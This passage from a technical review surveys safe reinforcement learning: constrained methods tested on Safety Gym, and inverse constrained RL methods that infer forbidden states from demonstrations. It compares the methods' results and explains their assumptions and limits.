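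The things the robot must avoid include "hazards" (circles on the floor that it can drive through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. It detects them with simulated lidar. The robot receives a reward for progress towards the current goal and for reaching it. Separately, it receives a cost of 1 for each step in which it does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. There are 18 constrained environments in all, with some unsafe objects at level 1 and many more at level 2.

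The environments do not come with a budget. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues allowed an expected total cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so the robot could act unsafely 2.5% of the time on average. Later researchers have often used the same budget.

Ji and colleagues released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. Besides navigation tasks, it has speed tasks, in which simulated robots such as Hopper and Ant must run forward as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit.

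### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues compared Lagrangian methods with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO searches for the small policy change that most improves the reward while keeping the predicted cost within the budget. To do this, it calculates a new penalty coefficient from scratch instead of keeping a running total. In principle, CPO should therefore keep the cost within the budget throughout training.

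The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with three runs in each. All figures are relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost and scores 1 in every column. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

| Method | Final return | Final cost above budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
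| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods but removed only about two fifths of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues blamed errors in its approximations and inferred that these environments were harder than those in the 2017 experiments, where CPO had done better. The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but lost most of the return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward, although the same robot learned to walk well when trained without regard to costs. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and warned that their results did not show each method's best performance.

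### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments support an adjustable weight over a fixed one, with some reservations. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO agents on Safety-Gymnasium with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, and plotted how return and cost varied with the weight. They rescaled the learning updates so that a weight of 1 balanced reward against cost in every task, but the weight that met a given budget still differed from task to task. With a budget of 25, the simple automatic update matched the best fixed weight on the navigation tasks Circle and Goal, and beat it on Button and Push. They attribute the advantage to the different path learning takes when the weight changes during training.

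An expanded version of the study covers eight tasks with two budgets each, and its results are more mixed. With a budget of 25 on the four speed tasks, the fixed weights chosen from the plots led to average costs between about 0.5 and 6, leaving most of the budget unused. The two automatic methods, plain and PID, ended between about 17 and 30. On Ant, the fixed weight produced a negative average return, while both automatic methods earned more than 3,300. But no method was best on every task, and the best method for a task sometimes changed with the budget. On Goal, none of them met the budget of 25. Results also varied so much between runs that a method within budget on average could still produce individual agents that exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter budget than the one they need.

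Their evidence against PID control is more limited. In the expanded study they tried one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off, so another setting might have done better. The result does show that PID needs careful tuning of its own.

They also question the habit of testing at a single budget. On one task, tightening the budget below about 20 sharply reduced the return, while loosening it above 20 gained little, so a comparison at 25 could miss the sharp drop. They recommend, for example, testing Goal at budgets of 15 and 40, and several speed tasks at 5 and 400.

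*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalty weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and reported the largest weight up to which an agent kept at least three quarters of its unpenalised return. This limit was 30 for the Point robot on a goal task, 10 for the Car robot on the corresponding task, and 1 in a different environment, DarkRoom. A weight tuned on one robot could therefore be a poor choice for another robot doing the same task.

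### Adding the cost spent so far to the state

A budget on average cost does not specify what an agent should do after incurring a high cost early in a run. Suppose instead that no single run may exceed a cost of 25, and that a hazard ten steps wide, with a cost of 1 per step, lies between a robot and its goal. If the robot has incurred a cost of 5, it can cross and stay within the budget, but if it has incurred 20, it has to go round. If the state contains only the robot's position and surroundings, it is the same in both cases, so the policy must choose actions the same way in both.

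*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state. The agent receives no penalty while this total stays within the limit. When the total first exceeds the limit, the method subtracts λ times the entire total from the reward, and it then subtracts λ times each further cost. If the limit is 25, a run that costs 24 loses nothing and a run that costs 26 loses 26λ. The penalties cancel the discount factor, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

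A large enough λ limits the probability of overspending. Let A be the highest expected return with no limit, and B the highest expected return of any policy that never exceeds the limit. The second policy pays no penalty, so the best penalised policy must score at least B. Its return before penalties is at most A, which leaves at most A − B for its expected penalty. Since every run over the limit loses more than λ times the limit, the probability of such a run is at most (A − B) divided by λ times the limit. To keep that probability below α, the designer needs

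λ ≥ (A − B) / (α × limit).

The bound is conservative. In the three-route example, with a limit of 0.5 per run and α = 0.1, it requires a λ of 80, although the agent gives up S once λ exceeds 4. The agent then takes no risk, but the designer would have accepted some. To reduce this excess caution, Jiang and colleagues start with a higher λ and multiply it by 0.95 whenever the highest cost among recent runs is within the limit.

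Designers can also change the penalty to suit the harm. If the penalty is λ times the excess over a budget of 25, a run that costs 26 loses λ and a run that costs 250 loses 225λ. This corresponds to a limit on the average excess, which counts very bad runs more heavily than those slightly over budget. A penalty that is the same for every run over budget corresponds instead to a limit on the probability of exceeding it. In both cases λ determines how strict the limit is, but the designer cannot tell in advance how strict a given λ will be.

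### Reshaping the reward with a learned cost critic

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, object that penalties based on the cost so far come too late, when the agent may already be heading for more violations. They train a "safety critic", a function that estimates the future cost of taking an action in a state and then following the current policy. Adding this estimate to the cost already spent gives a predicted total, C, for the run. The agent's reward at each step is then multiplied by

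f = [1 − bᶜ⁻ᵈ] × bᵈ/(bᵈ − 1),

where the exponent c − d stands for the predicted total C minus the budget d, and b is a constant greater than 1. With b = 3 and d = 25, the multiplier is 1 when the predicted total is 0 and still about 0.89 at 23. It falls to 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. The agent keeps nearly all of its reward until it approaches the budget, and beyond that point further progress on the task counts against it.

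This replaces the multiplier λ with a formula whose value changes as soon as the predicted cost does. It also lets the policy learn directly from the critic, because the algorithm calculates how a change in the policy would change the predicted cost and therefore the weight on the reward. Without that calculation, agents learned more slowly and less consistently in two test environments.

The scheme works poorly if the critic is inaccurate. If the true total will be 25 and the critic predicts 23, the agent keeps 89% of a reward that it should lose entirely. The formula also relies on positive rewards. If an unsafe step has a reward of zero, multiplying that reward adds no penalty, and a negative reward becomes a gain once the multiplier is negative.

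Zhang and Guo tested the method in six Safety Gym environments, with three runs each. CPO again far exceeded the budget. Their method and PPO-Lagrangian both stayed close to it, and theirs earned more reward. But their method started with a budget of 50 and lowered it steadily to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps. When the budget was 25 from the start, agents in the harder of two environments earned much less reward, so the extra risk early in training helped them learn to be both safe and useful.

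### What the agent pays to learn, and what it never learns

Every method in this section needs the cost at each step, and the agents in these experiments learned about costs mostly by incurring them. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods that don't store past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Their Point and Car agents each trained for 10 million steps. An agent that kept exactly to the budget throughout could still have spent 250,000 of those steps doing something unsafe, which is harmless in a simulator but could be disastrous on a road.

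A policy that performs well at the end of training may have incurred high costs while it was learning. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues had proposed also reporting the average cost over all of training, as in the last column of their results. They acknowledged that this average can be the same for a steady run and for one that swings between very safe and very dangerous policies.

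Like any limit on an average, the budget also allows rare disasters. With a budget of 25, an agent could spend one whole episode in 40 inside a hazard if it avoided hazards in the other 39. The usual Safety Gym cost doesn't measure the severity of harm either, because a light touch and a violent collision both cost 1 per step. Limits on individual runs, such as those of Jiang and colleagues, address rare disasters, but accounting for severity requires a better cost function.

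An adjustable weight is no better than a fixed one at penalising a harm that the cost function omits. In Safety Gym, for example, the level 1 goal environments include a vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the measured cost. An agent can therefore break the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constrained learning only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human data could learn costs too. They also conjecture that a learned prohibition would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, because a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

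## Inferring forbidden states from safe demonstrations

When the cost is unobserved, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) identifies routes that score well under the known reward but that the expert avoids, because those routes are probably forbidden.

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that can reach its goal by either of two bridges and earns more reward the sooner it arrives. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert, who knows about the lion, takes the upper one. By comparing the expert's route with the route that earns the most reward, an agent can learn to avoid the lower bridge without knowing about the lion.

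The comparison does not show exactly which states are forbidden, because the quicker route passes through many states that the expert avoided. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) note that an earlier method by Chou and others could list these candidate states but had no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry's method ranks them by likelihood.

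### Ranking prohibitions by likelihood

Scobee and Sastry assume that the expert usually, but not always, picks a route with a high return. In a world without randomness, the probability of a trajectory τ with return R(τ) is

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted trajectories. The number β measures how strictly the expert pursues reward. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the best route.

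Banning a state removes every trajectory through it from Z. The numerator for each remaining trajectory stays the same, so each becomes more probable. The ban that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

In the three-route example, the routes S, L and R return 10, 6 and 2, and the expert always takes L. With β = 1, the model predicts these choices:

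| Prohibited routes | Probability of S | Probability of L | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| S | 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| S and R | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Banning S multiplies the probability of each demonstration by about 55. Banning R as well multiplies it by only about 1.02. After ten trips by L, the evidence for a ban is a factor of more than 10¹⁷ for S but only 1.2 for R. The hazards on the two routes have the same cost, but the demonstrations provide almost no evidence of the one on R because no reward makes that route tempting.

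A less single-minded expert would reveal more about R and less about S. With β = 0.5, the two factors are about 7.5 and 1.14.

Scobee and Sastry use a greedy algorithm to find several bans. It starts with none and calculates the proportion of trajectories that each possible ban would rule out under the current model. It discards any ban that conflicts with a demonstration, adds the remaining one that rules out the most, and repeats. Greedy choices may miss the best combination, but the first two bans together rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and for longer lists the guarantee never falls below about 63%.

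The algorithm also needs a stopping rule so that it doesn't ban everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry measure the gap between the demonstrated and predicted behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The algorithm stops when the next ban would reduce the gap by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.1 in their main tests. In the three-route example, banning S reduces the gap by 4.0 and banning R by 0.018, so the algorithm bans only S. A threshold of 0.01 would lead it to ban R too, but it would also ban a harmless route with a return of 2, because the expert's failure to take that route would look exactly the same as the failure to take R.

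A prohibition can cover a state, an action or a feature, such as a type of ground, and it can reflect a physical limit as well as a rule. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a car might never exceed 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never exceed 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. The algorithm would infer both limits in the same way, and the demonstrations do not show which one is a legal limit and which one is physical.

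The first test used a grid of 9 by 9 cells, where simulated agents travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that few agents would have made even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm matched the demonstrated behaviour closely, but many of the prohibitions it inferred were wrong.

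To test their algorithm on human data, Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the walkers' reward by inverse reinforcement learning from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered as forbidden, but enough to make visits to the others unlikely. It also wrongly marked three squares elsewhere.

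If the expert takes S by mistake even once in a hundred trips, a ban on S would give that trip a probability of zero, so the algorithm can never ban S. Scobee and Sastry therefore require every demonstration to respect every constraint the algorithm is meant to find. They also assume that randomness in the world has little effect on behaviour.

### Replacing the list with a classifier

The greedy algorithm has to evaluate every state and action separately, and it requires a model of how each action changes the state. Neither is practical for a walking robot, whose joints move through a continuous range of positions. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of prohibitions with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A trajectory's score is the product of the outputs at all its steps, so a single output near 0 brings the whole score close to 0.

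Training alternates between two parts. In the inner part, a learner looks for the policy with the highest return under the current network, with 1 − ζ(s, a) as the cost of each step. In the outer part, the algorithm compares the learner's trajectories with the expert's and changes the network's parameters in the direction

average of ∇log ζ over expert trajectories − average of ∇log ζ over learner trajectories.

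Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction that raises log ζ fastest. The update raises ζ on steps the expert takes and lowers it on steps the learner takes, so the two effects cancel where both behave alike. Where only the learner goes, ζ falls, and the learner has to find another route in the next round. In the three-route example, the learner first takes S, the update lowers ζ on S, and the learner switches to L. Neither the expert nor the learner then has much reason to visit R, so the network still receives little information about it.

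The network would otherwise tend to overfit the limited data, so Anwar and colleagues penalise the total amount of prohibition. This favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

The inner part is an ordinary CMDP, which they solve with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. They want hard constraints, which would mean a budget of zero. But the network's output never quite reaches 1, so every step has at least a tiny cost and no policy could meet that budget. They therefore use a very small positive one. They also reward the learner for randomness in its choices, so that its behaviour follows the same probability model as the expert's.

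Solving a CMDP in every round is slow, so the algorithm uses one learner for several updates of the network. It corrects for the outdated learner by weighting each step by the ratio of the new ζ to the old. If ζ has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 at some step, the learner's visits there count half as much. When the policies that correspond to the new and old networks become too different, the algorithm stops updating the network and trains the learner again. Some later researchers have questioned whether the inner part needs a constrained learner.

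Since the learner begins with no constraints, it goes straight to the states the expert was avoiding. This is harmless in a simulator but would be harmful in the real world. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) makes this one of its main criticisms of ICRL, along with the method's heavy demands for computation and data and its few guarantees of finding the right constraint.

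They contrast it with constrained inverse optimal control, an engineering method that examines small changes to a demonstrated path. If a small change would raise the reward and the expert did not make it, a constraint must be blocking it at that point. In the method's equations, each constraint has a multiplier at each moment, which can be above zero only where the path touches the constraint's boundary. A constraint that the expert never reaches therefore has no effect on the equations, much like the hazard on R. The method needs few demonstrations and no risky exploration, but it typically requires exact equations of motion and a known form for the constraint, such as a circle of unknown radius.

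### Testing on constraints that researchers already know

Researchers cannot check an inferred constraint against human driving, say, because nobody knows exactly which constraints the drivers were following. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a benchmark from experts whose constraints they had chosen themselves. They trained a PPO-Lagrangian agent with the true cost, recorded its behaviour, discarded the runs that broke the constraint, and gave the rest to methods that could not see the cost. Besides highway driving, the benchmark includes five simulated robots:

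- Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker must not go further back than position −3, although they can move backwards more easily than forwards and earn reward for distance.
- Swimmer finds it easier to move forwards, and must not pass position 0.5.
- Biased Pendulum balances a pole on a cart. Its reward per step rises from 0.1 to 1 as the cart moves slightly to the left, but the cart must not go further left than −0.015.

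Liu and colleagues chose these limits so that an agent unaware of them would tend to break them in pursuit of reward. Every constraint in these tasks is therefore like the hazard on S, and the benchmark provides little evidence about hazards like the one on R.

They also proposed their own method, variational ICRL. The network of Anwar and colleagues gives each step a single number, so 0.5 could mean strong evidence that a step is borderline or no evidence either way. The variational version instead outputs the two parameters, α and β, of a Beta distribution, which describes how probable each value between 0 and 1 is. (This β is unrelated to the expert's β above.) The average value is α/(α + β), so it is 0.5 whether both parameters are 2 or both are 200, but the distribution is wide at 2 and narrow at 200. During training, the method draws values from the distribution and requires the learner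 to respect the resulting constraints, so uncertainty makes the learner more cautious. A penalty for straying from a prior distribution limits both the amount of prohibition and its spread.

The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the true constraint. The adversarial method subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of using a constrained learner. The plain classifier separates expert steps from learner steps without the probability model. The maximum-entropy method is by Anwar and colleagues.

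| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% |
| Plain classifier | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% |
| Maximum entropy | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% |
| Variational | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% |

The variational method did best overall, but not in every environment. On Half-Cheetah it never broke the constraint in the test runs and collected a reward of 3,810 without a violation, compared with 3,020 for the maximum-entropy method. On Walker the adversarial method never broke the constraint but earned only 28, against 93 for the variational method and 127 for maximum entropy. Results varied widely between runs. On Pendulum and Swimmer, every method broke a simple limit on position in more than a third of runs, although an agent told the true cost learned to stay within the same limits.

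Liu and colleagues also had the experts take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. The learned policies became less safe as the proportion rose. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, though its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. A classifier can tolerate some bad demonstrations because it weighs how often the expert and the learner visit a state, whereas under Scobee and Sastry's rule a single visit by the expert permanently rules out prohibiting that state. Small random disturbances to the robots' movements did little harm, and moderate ones sometimes made the policies safer because they led the methods to infer stricter constraints.

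A further test on four 7-by-7 grids showed a problem that violation rates don't measure. Most of the methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but in most settings they marked more cells as forbidden than really were, despite penalties meant to keep that number small. This did not affect the policies because an agent with the same task as the expert had no need to enter the wrongly forbidden cells, though an agent with a different task might.

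### Why one task forbids too much

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain the excess by describing ICRL as a game. One player chooses a constraint that assigns as much cost as possible to the learner and as little as possible to the expert. The other chooses the learner's policy, which must earn as much reward as it can without incurring more of that cost than the expert does. If the learner's choices are partly random, as in the maximum-entropy methods, it has some chance of visiting every reachable state. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every reachable state that the expert does not visit, whether or not it is dangerous.

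This answer does no harm on the original task, though it is useless for a new one. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the game produces a constraint under which the learner gets at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint. The expert need not be optimal. In tests with a simulated four-legged ant, they trained on experts with random noise in their actions. The method did not recover the true constraint exactly, but the learned policies got more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe.

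They address the excessive bans by using demonstrations of several tasks. In their example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In the multi-task game, each task has its own known reward and its own learner, but all learners must obey the same constraint. The constraint player compares the learners' combined behaviour with the experts' combined behaviour.

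Additional tasks can provide evidence that a route is safe or that it is dangerous. If an expert with a different goal crosses a state, the constraint player has less to gain by forbidding it. Conversely, suppose widening the road on R raises its return to 13, and the expert still takes L. Under Scobee and Sastry's model, with S already banned, banning R now makes each trip along L about 1,100 times as probable, compared with 1.02 times before the widening.

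Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze for the simulated ant. They made the walls permeable but gave the experts a cost of 1 for each step through one. Each of the ten tasks had a different combination of a start on the left and a goal on the right. The learners had the demonstrations and the rewards but never encountered the real walls. With data from all ten tasks, the method matched the experts' performance and safety within one round and recovered the approximate layout of the walls after several more. With data from one task, it inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks.

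The method has to combine the tasks during training. Taking the average or maximum of ten separately trained constraints did not recover the maze. The maximum fails because it keeps every false wall learned from any one task.

Collecting enough tasks may be difficult. To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues require as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, with 81 cells and eight possible moves, that would be 648 policies. Each expert must also be optimal, give up some reward because of the constraint, and behave in a way that no mixture of the others could reproduce. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions strong and argue that exact recovery is the wrong goal, since the learned constraint only needs to cover places the agent might otherwise go.

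A weaker guarantee applies to new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. With enough tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average, nearly as safe and successful as the experts'. The number of tasks required grows slowly with the number of constraints under consideration, but it grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee holds only on average, a task that takes the agent somewhere unusual may still go badly.

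Restricting the set of possible constraints also helps. In two single-task experiments, the ant had to stay below a speed limit or on one side of a diagonal line. Kim and colleagues specified which quantities mattered and allowed only linear functions of them, and the method recovered both true limits. This required the designers to know roughly what kind of constraint to look for.

### States from which failure is inevitable

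Even demonstrations that covered every safe state would not show exactly what the expert was trying to avoid. A careful driver's demonstrations contain neither collisions nor the states that Thomas and colleagues called irrecoverable, from which a collision is bound to follow.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that ICRL learns to forbid both the states in which failure has already happened and the states from which worst-case disturbances, such as wind, would cause failure whatever the system does. Engineers call the first group the failure set, and the two groups together the backward reachable tube.

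An expert who avoids the whole tube also avoids the failure set, because the failure set lies inside the tube. An expert who always avoids the failure set must also stay out of the tube, because anyone who enters it cannot be sure of avoiding failure. The two experts therefore have the same best policies, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which of them made the recordings.

Qadri and colleagues then consider the first round of an idealised version of ICRL. The learner has no constraints yet and behaves partly at random, so it visits every state with some probability. They assume that the expert also visits every state outside the tube. The best classifier scores each state by

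log(frequency of the learner's visits / frequency of the expert's visits).

This is infinite inside the tube, where the expert never goes, and finite everywhere else. It assumes that the demonstrations cover every state outside the tube, which is demanding for a single task, but demonstrations of many tasks together come closer to satisfying it. If they leave gaps, the learned constraint will also forbid safe states that no expert visited. In practice, the constraint can therefore be larger than the failure set both because the tube can be larger and because the demonstrations can leave gaps.

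To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car moving on a flat surface around a circular obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. They trained experts on about 200 combinations of start and goal for each version, then applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to the recorded demonstrations. They also calculated the true tubes with a standard numerical method that requires knowledge of the obstacle. The learned constraint resembled the tube for both cars. The agile car's tube was not much larger than the obstacle, while the sluggish car's tube and learned constraint both extended well beyond it. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations covered poorly.

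This result helps explain Anwar and colleagues' claim that learned constraints transfer to agents with different bodies. According to Qadri and colleagues, earlier studies commonly used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same. Differences in how agents move would then have had little effect on the constraint.

The differences matter for less agile systems. Suppose a car and a lorry are approaching a wall at 20 metres per second. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The lorry can brake only half as hard, so it needs 50 metres. A constraint learned from lorry drivers forbids being within 50 metres of the wall at this speed. A car that obeys it will start braking far earlier than necessary, and on a narrow road it may have no permitted route.

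Qadri and colleagues argue, without an experiment, that a constraint learned from a moderately agile system also makes a less agile one too cautious. This does not seem to follow if the more agile system can do everything the less agile one can. If the car cannot avoid hitting the wall from a given state, neither can the lorry, so the lorry loses nothing by avoiding that state. But the car's constraint also allows states between 25 and 50 metres from the wall, where the lorry can no longer stop. The lorry's controller would have to determine separately that it must brake sooner.

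Learning the tube has advantages when the system stays the same. An agent that knows which states make failure unavoidable has fewer policies to search through and is warned before it fails. Massiani and colleagues recommended penalising an agent at the first sign that an accident is unavoidable, and a learned tube marks those states without anyone having to calculate them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses multi-task constraint learning in this way to train functions that engineers use to keep a system inside a safe region.

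Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from systems that move differently, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. They have not tested this. For the car and the lorry, it would reduce the forbidden distance in front of the wall from 50 metres to 25, but not to zero, because the result can be only as precise as the most agile system allows.

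### Experts who want different things

All these methods assume that the learner knows what each expert was trying to achieve, but recordings from a group of people may not include that information. Suppose some travellers in the three-route example enjoy the scenery on L, so their reward for taking it is 12 instead of 6. They would usually take L even if S had no hazard. Under Scobee and Sastry's model, banning S makes each of their trips only about 1.14 times as probable. An observer who wrongly assumes they have the standard reward would calculate that a ban makes each trip 55 times as probable, and would mistake their preference for L for a ban on S.

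Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate the two. Their method assumes a fixed number of expert types, which weight features such as grass or rocks differently but all obey the same constraints. The algorithm estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type, then adjusts each type's weights to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it. It also adds prohibitions greedily, much as Scobee and Sastry do, as long as they make the full set of trajectories sufficiently more likely. It repeats these steps for a set number of rounds.

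The method was tested on small grids with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and forbidden water. Some experts preferred to walk on grass and others on rocks, and their trajectories were not labelled by preference. From ten trajectories of each type, the method recovered the general pattern of both preferences. It marked the water as forbidden, but also marked some harmless cells that neither type of expert had visited.

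On a 5-by-5 grid, its average squared error in the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a method derived from Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. If every error were a wrongly marked cell, 0.027 would mean less than one wrong cell per grid on average, and 0.25 would mean about six.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that this is weaker evidence against assuming a single type of expert than it appears. They ran their own method on each of 50 sets of mixed recordings, once assuming one type of expert and once assuming two.

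| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Forbidden cells found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Marked cells that were truly forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |

The version with two types was slightly better on every measure, but the differences were much smaller than the variation between sets of recordings. Even with one type, the method had about a tenth of the error of the other two methods, so separating the experts into groups cannot explain most of its advantage. It may come from learning the reward weights from the recordings, since the other methods take the reward as given, but the experiments do not isolate that difference.

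The test was also easy for a single set of weights, because both types travelled between the same two corners and neither ever entered the water, so both types' recordings indicated the same forbidden cells. Experts with conflicting goals on a larger map might be harder to combine. The designers would have to choose the number of types in advance, and a wrong choice could merge different preferences or split a single one.

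The method still relies on every expert obeying the same rules. It can forbid only states that appear in none of the recordings, so if one expert enters a state, the method must allow it for everyone. If the recordings included an ambulance crossing a junction on a red light, the method could not forbid other drivers from doing the same.

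## Whether demonstrations should yield a constraint or a reward penalty

The inverse constrained methods of Anwar, Kim and their colleagues learn a cost function and then treat it as a constraint, with a budget and a multiplier that adjusts during training. A simpler option is to learn a penalty that, when added to the known reward at each step, makes the expert's behaviour optimal. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with part of the reward already known, and it needs neither a budget nor a multiplier. Researchers disagree about how much a learner loses by using a penalty instead of a constraint.

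### Two arguments against a learned penalty

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a learned penalty cannot replace a constraint. They prove two propositions, and the three-route example with a budget of 0.5 illustrates both. Suppose the expert follows the best policy within that budget, taking S on half of all trips and L on the other half, for an expected return of 8.

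According to the first proposition, in some problems any reward IRL could infer from the expert also makes an unsafe policy optimal. An observer who ignores the constraint needs a reward under which the expert's half-and-half policy is optimal. As with a fixed weight on a known cost, this requires a tie between S and L, so "always S" is as good as the expert's policy.

Lindner and colleagues prove the proposition with a starker case. There is one state with two actions. Each action incurs its own cost of 1, and each cost has a limit of one half. Only choosing each action with probability one half keeps both costs within their limits. Any reward that makes this policy optimal also makes it optimal to always take the same action, which breaks one of the limits.

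The second proposition concerns several tasks. Suppose that the reward for S is 20 in a second task and that everything else, including the budget, stays the same. The expert still takes S half the time. To make S and L tie, the penalty on S must be 10 − 6 = 4 in the first task and 20 − 6 = 14 in the second. No single penalty explains both sets of demonstrations, even for an observer who knows both rewards, but a constraint to cross the hazard on at most half of all trips does.

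A learner that learns a penalty of 4 will always take S in the second task. One that learns 14 will always take L in the first, which is safe but gives up 2 units of return. One that compromises on 9 gets both tasks wrong, because it never takes S in the first and always takes it in the second.

### A safe set built from the demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues propose an alternative, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which learns constraints rather than a penalty and does not need to know what the experts wanted. For example, it can learn from one driver who wants to turn left and another who wants to turn right, as long as both obey the same constraints.

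The designers choose features, which are numbers that describe each step, such as whether the car is speeding. For each demonstrator, the algorithm adds up each feature's discounted values over each trajectory, then averages the totals across that demonstrator's trajectories. These averages are the demonstrator's feature expectations, and they form a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The algorithm then computes the convex hull of all the points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them (usually a triangle for three points on a sheet of paper). The agent may follow any policy whose feature expectations fall inside the hull.

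The proof that every such policy is safe assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, so a policy's expected total cost is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. A point in the hull is a weighted average of the demonstrators' points, so its cost is a weighted average of their costs. If no demonstrator exceeds the budget, the average cannot exceed it. The argument covers every constraint at once, and the learner does not have to know how many there are or what their budgets are. It requires the demonstrators to be safe but not to be good at their tasks.

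Each flat side of the hull corresponds to a linear inequality, which works as a cost function with a budget. CoCoRL passes these inequalities and the new task's reward to an ordinary algorithm for constrained problems.

In the three-route example, suppose one demonstrator likes the scenery and always takes L, while another takes S on half of all trips. If the only feature is the share of trips that cross the hazard on S, the hull is the interval from 0 to 0.5. When the reward for S is 20, the best policy in the hull takes S half the time, which is correct. With the second demonstrator alone, the hull would be the single point 0.5. The agent would have to cross the hazard on exactly half of its trips, even in a task where L had the higher reward, because the method does not assume that fewer crossings are safer.

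Kim and colleagues describe CoCoRL as assuming that any unseen behaviour is unsafe. Lindner and colleagues prove that a learner needs this much caution to guarantee safety unless it makes further assumptions, because any policy outside the convex hull of the demonstrations breaks some possible set of constraints that every demonstrator obeys.

The hull may therefore start out much smaller than the true safe set. If rewards are linear in the features, the best safe policy lies at a corner of the true safe set, so the learner needs demonstrations at the relevant corners. Lindner and colleagues bound the number of demonstrators needed when each is optimal for a randomly drawn reward. For a safe set with ten corners, about 1,060 demonstrators are enough to keep the chance of missing the best safe policy for a new reward to at most 5%. This is a worst-case figure, but the number of corners can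 grow very quickly with the number of features.

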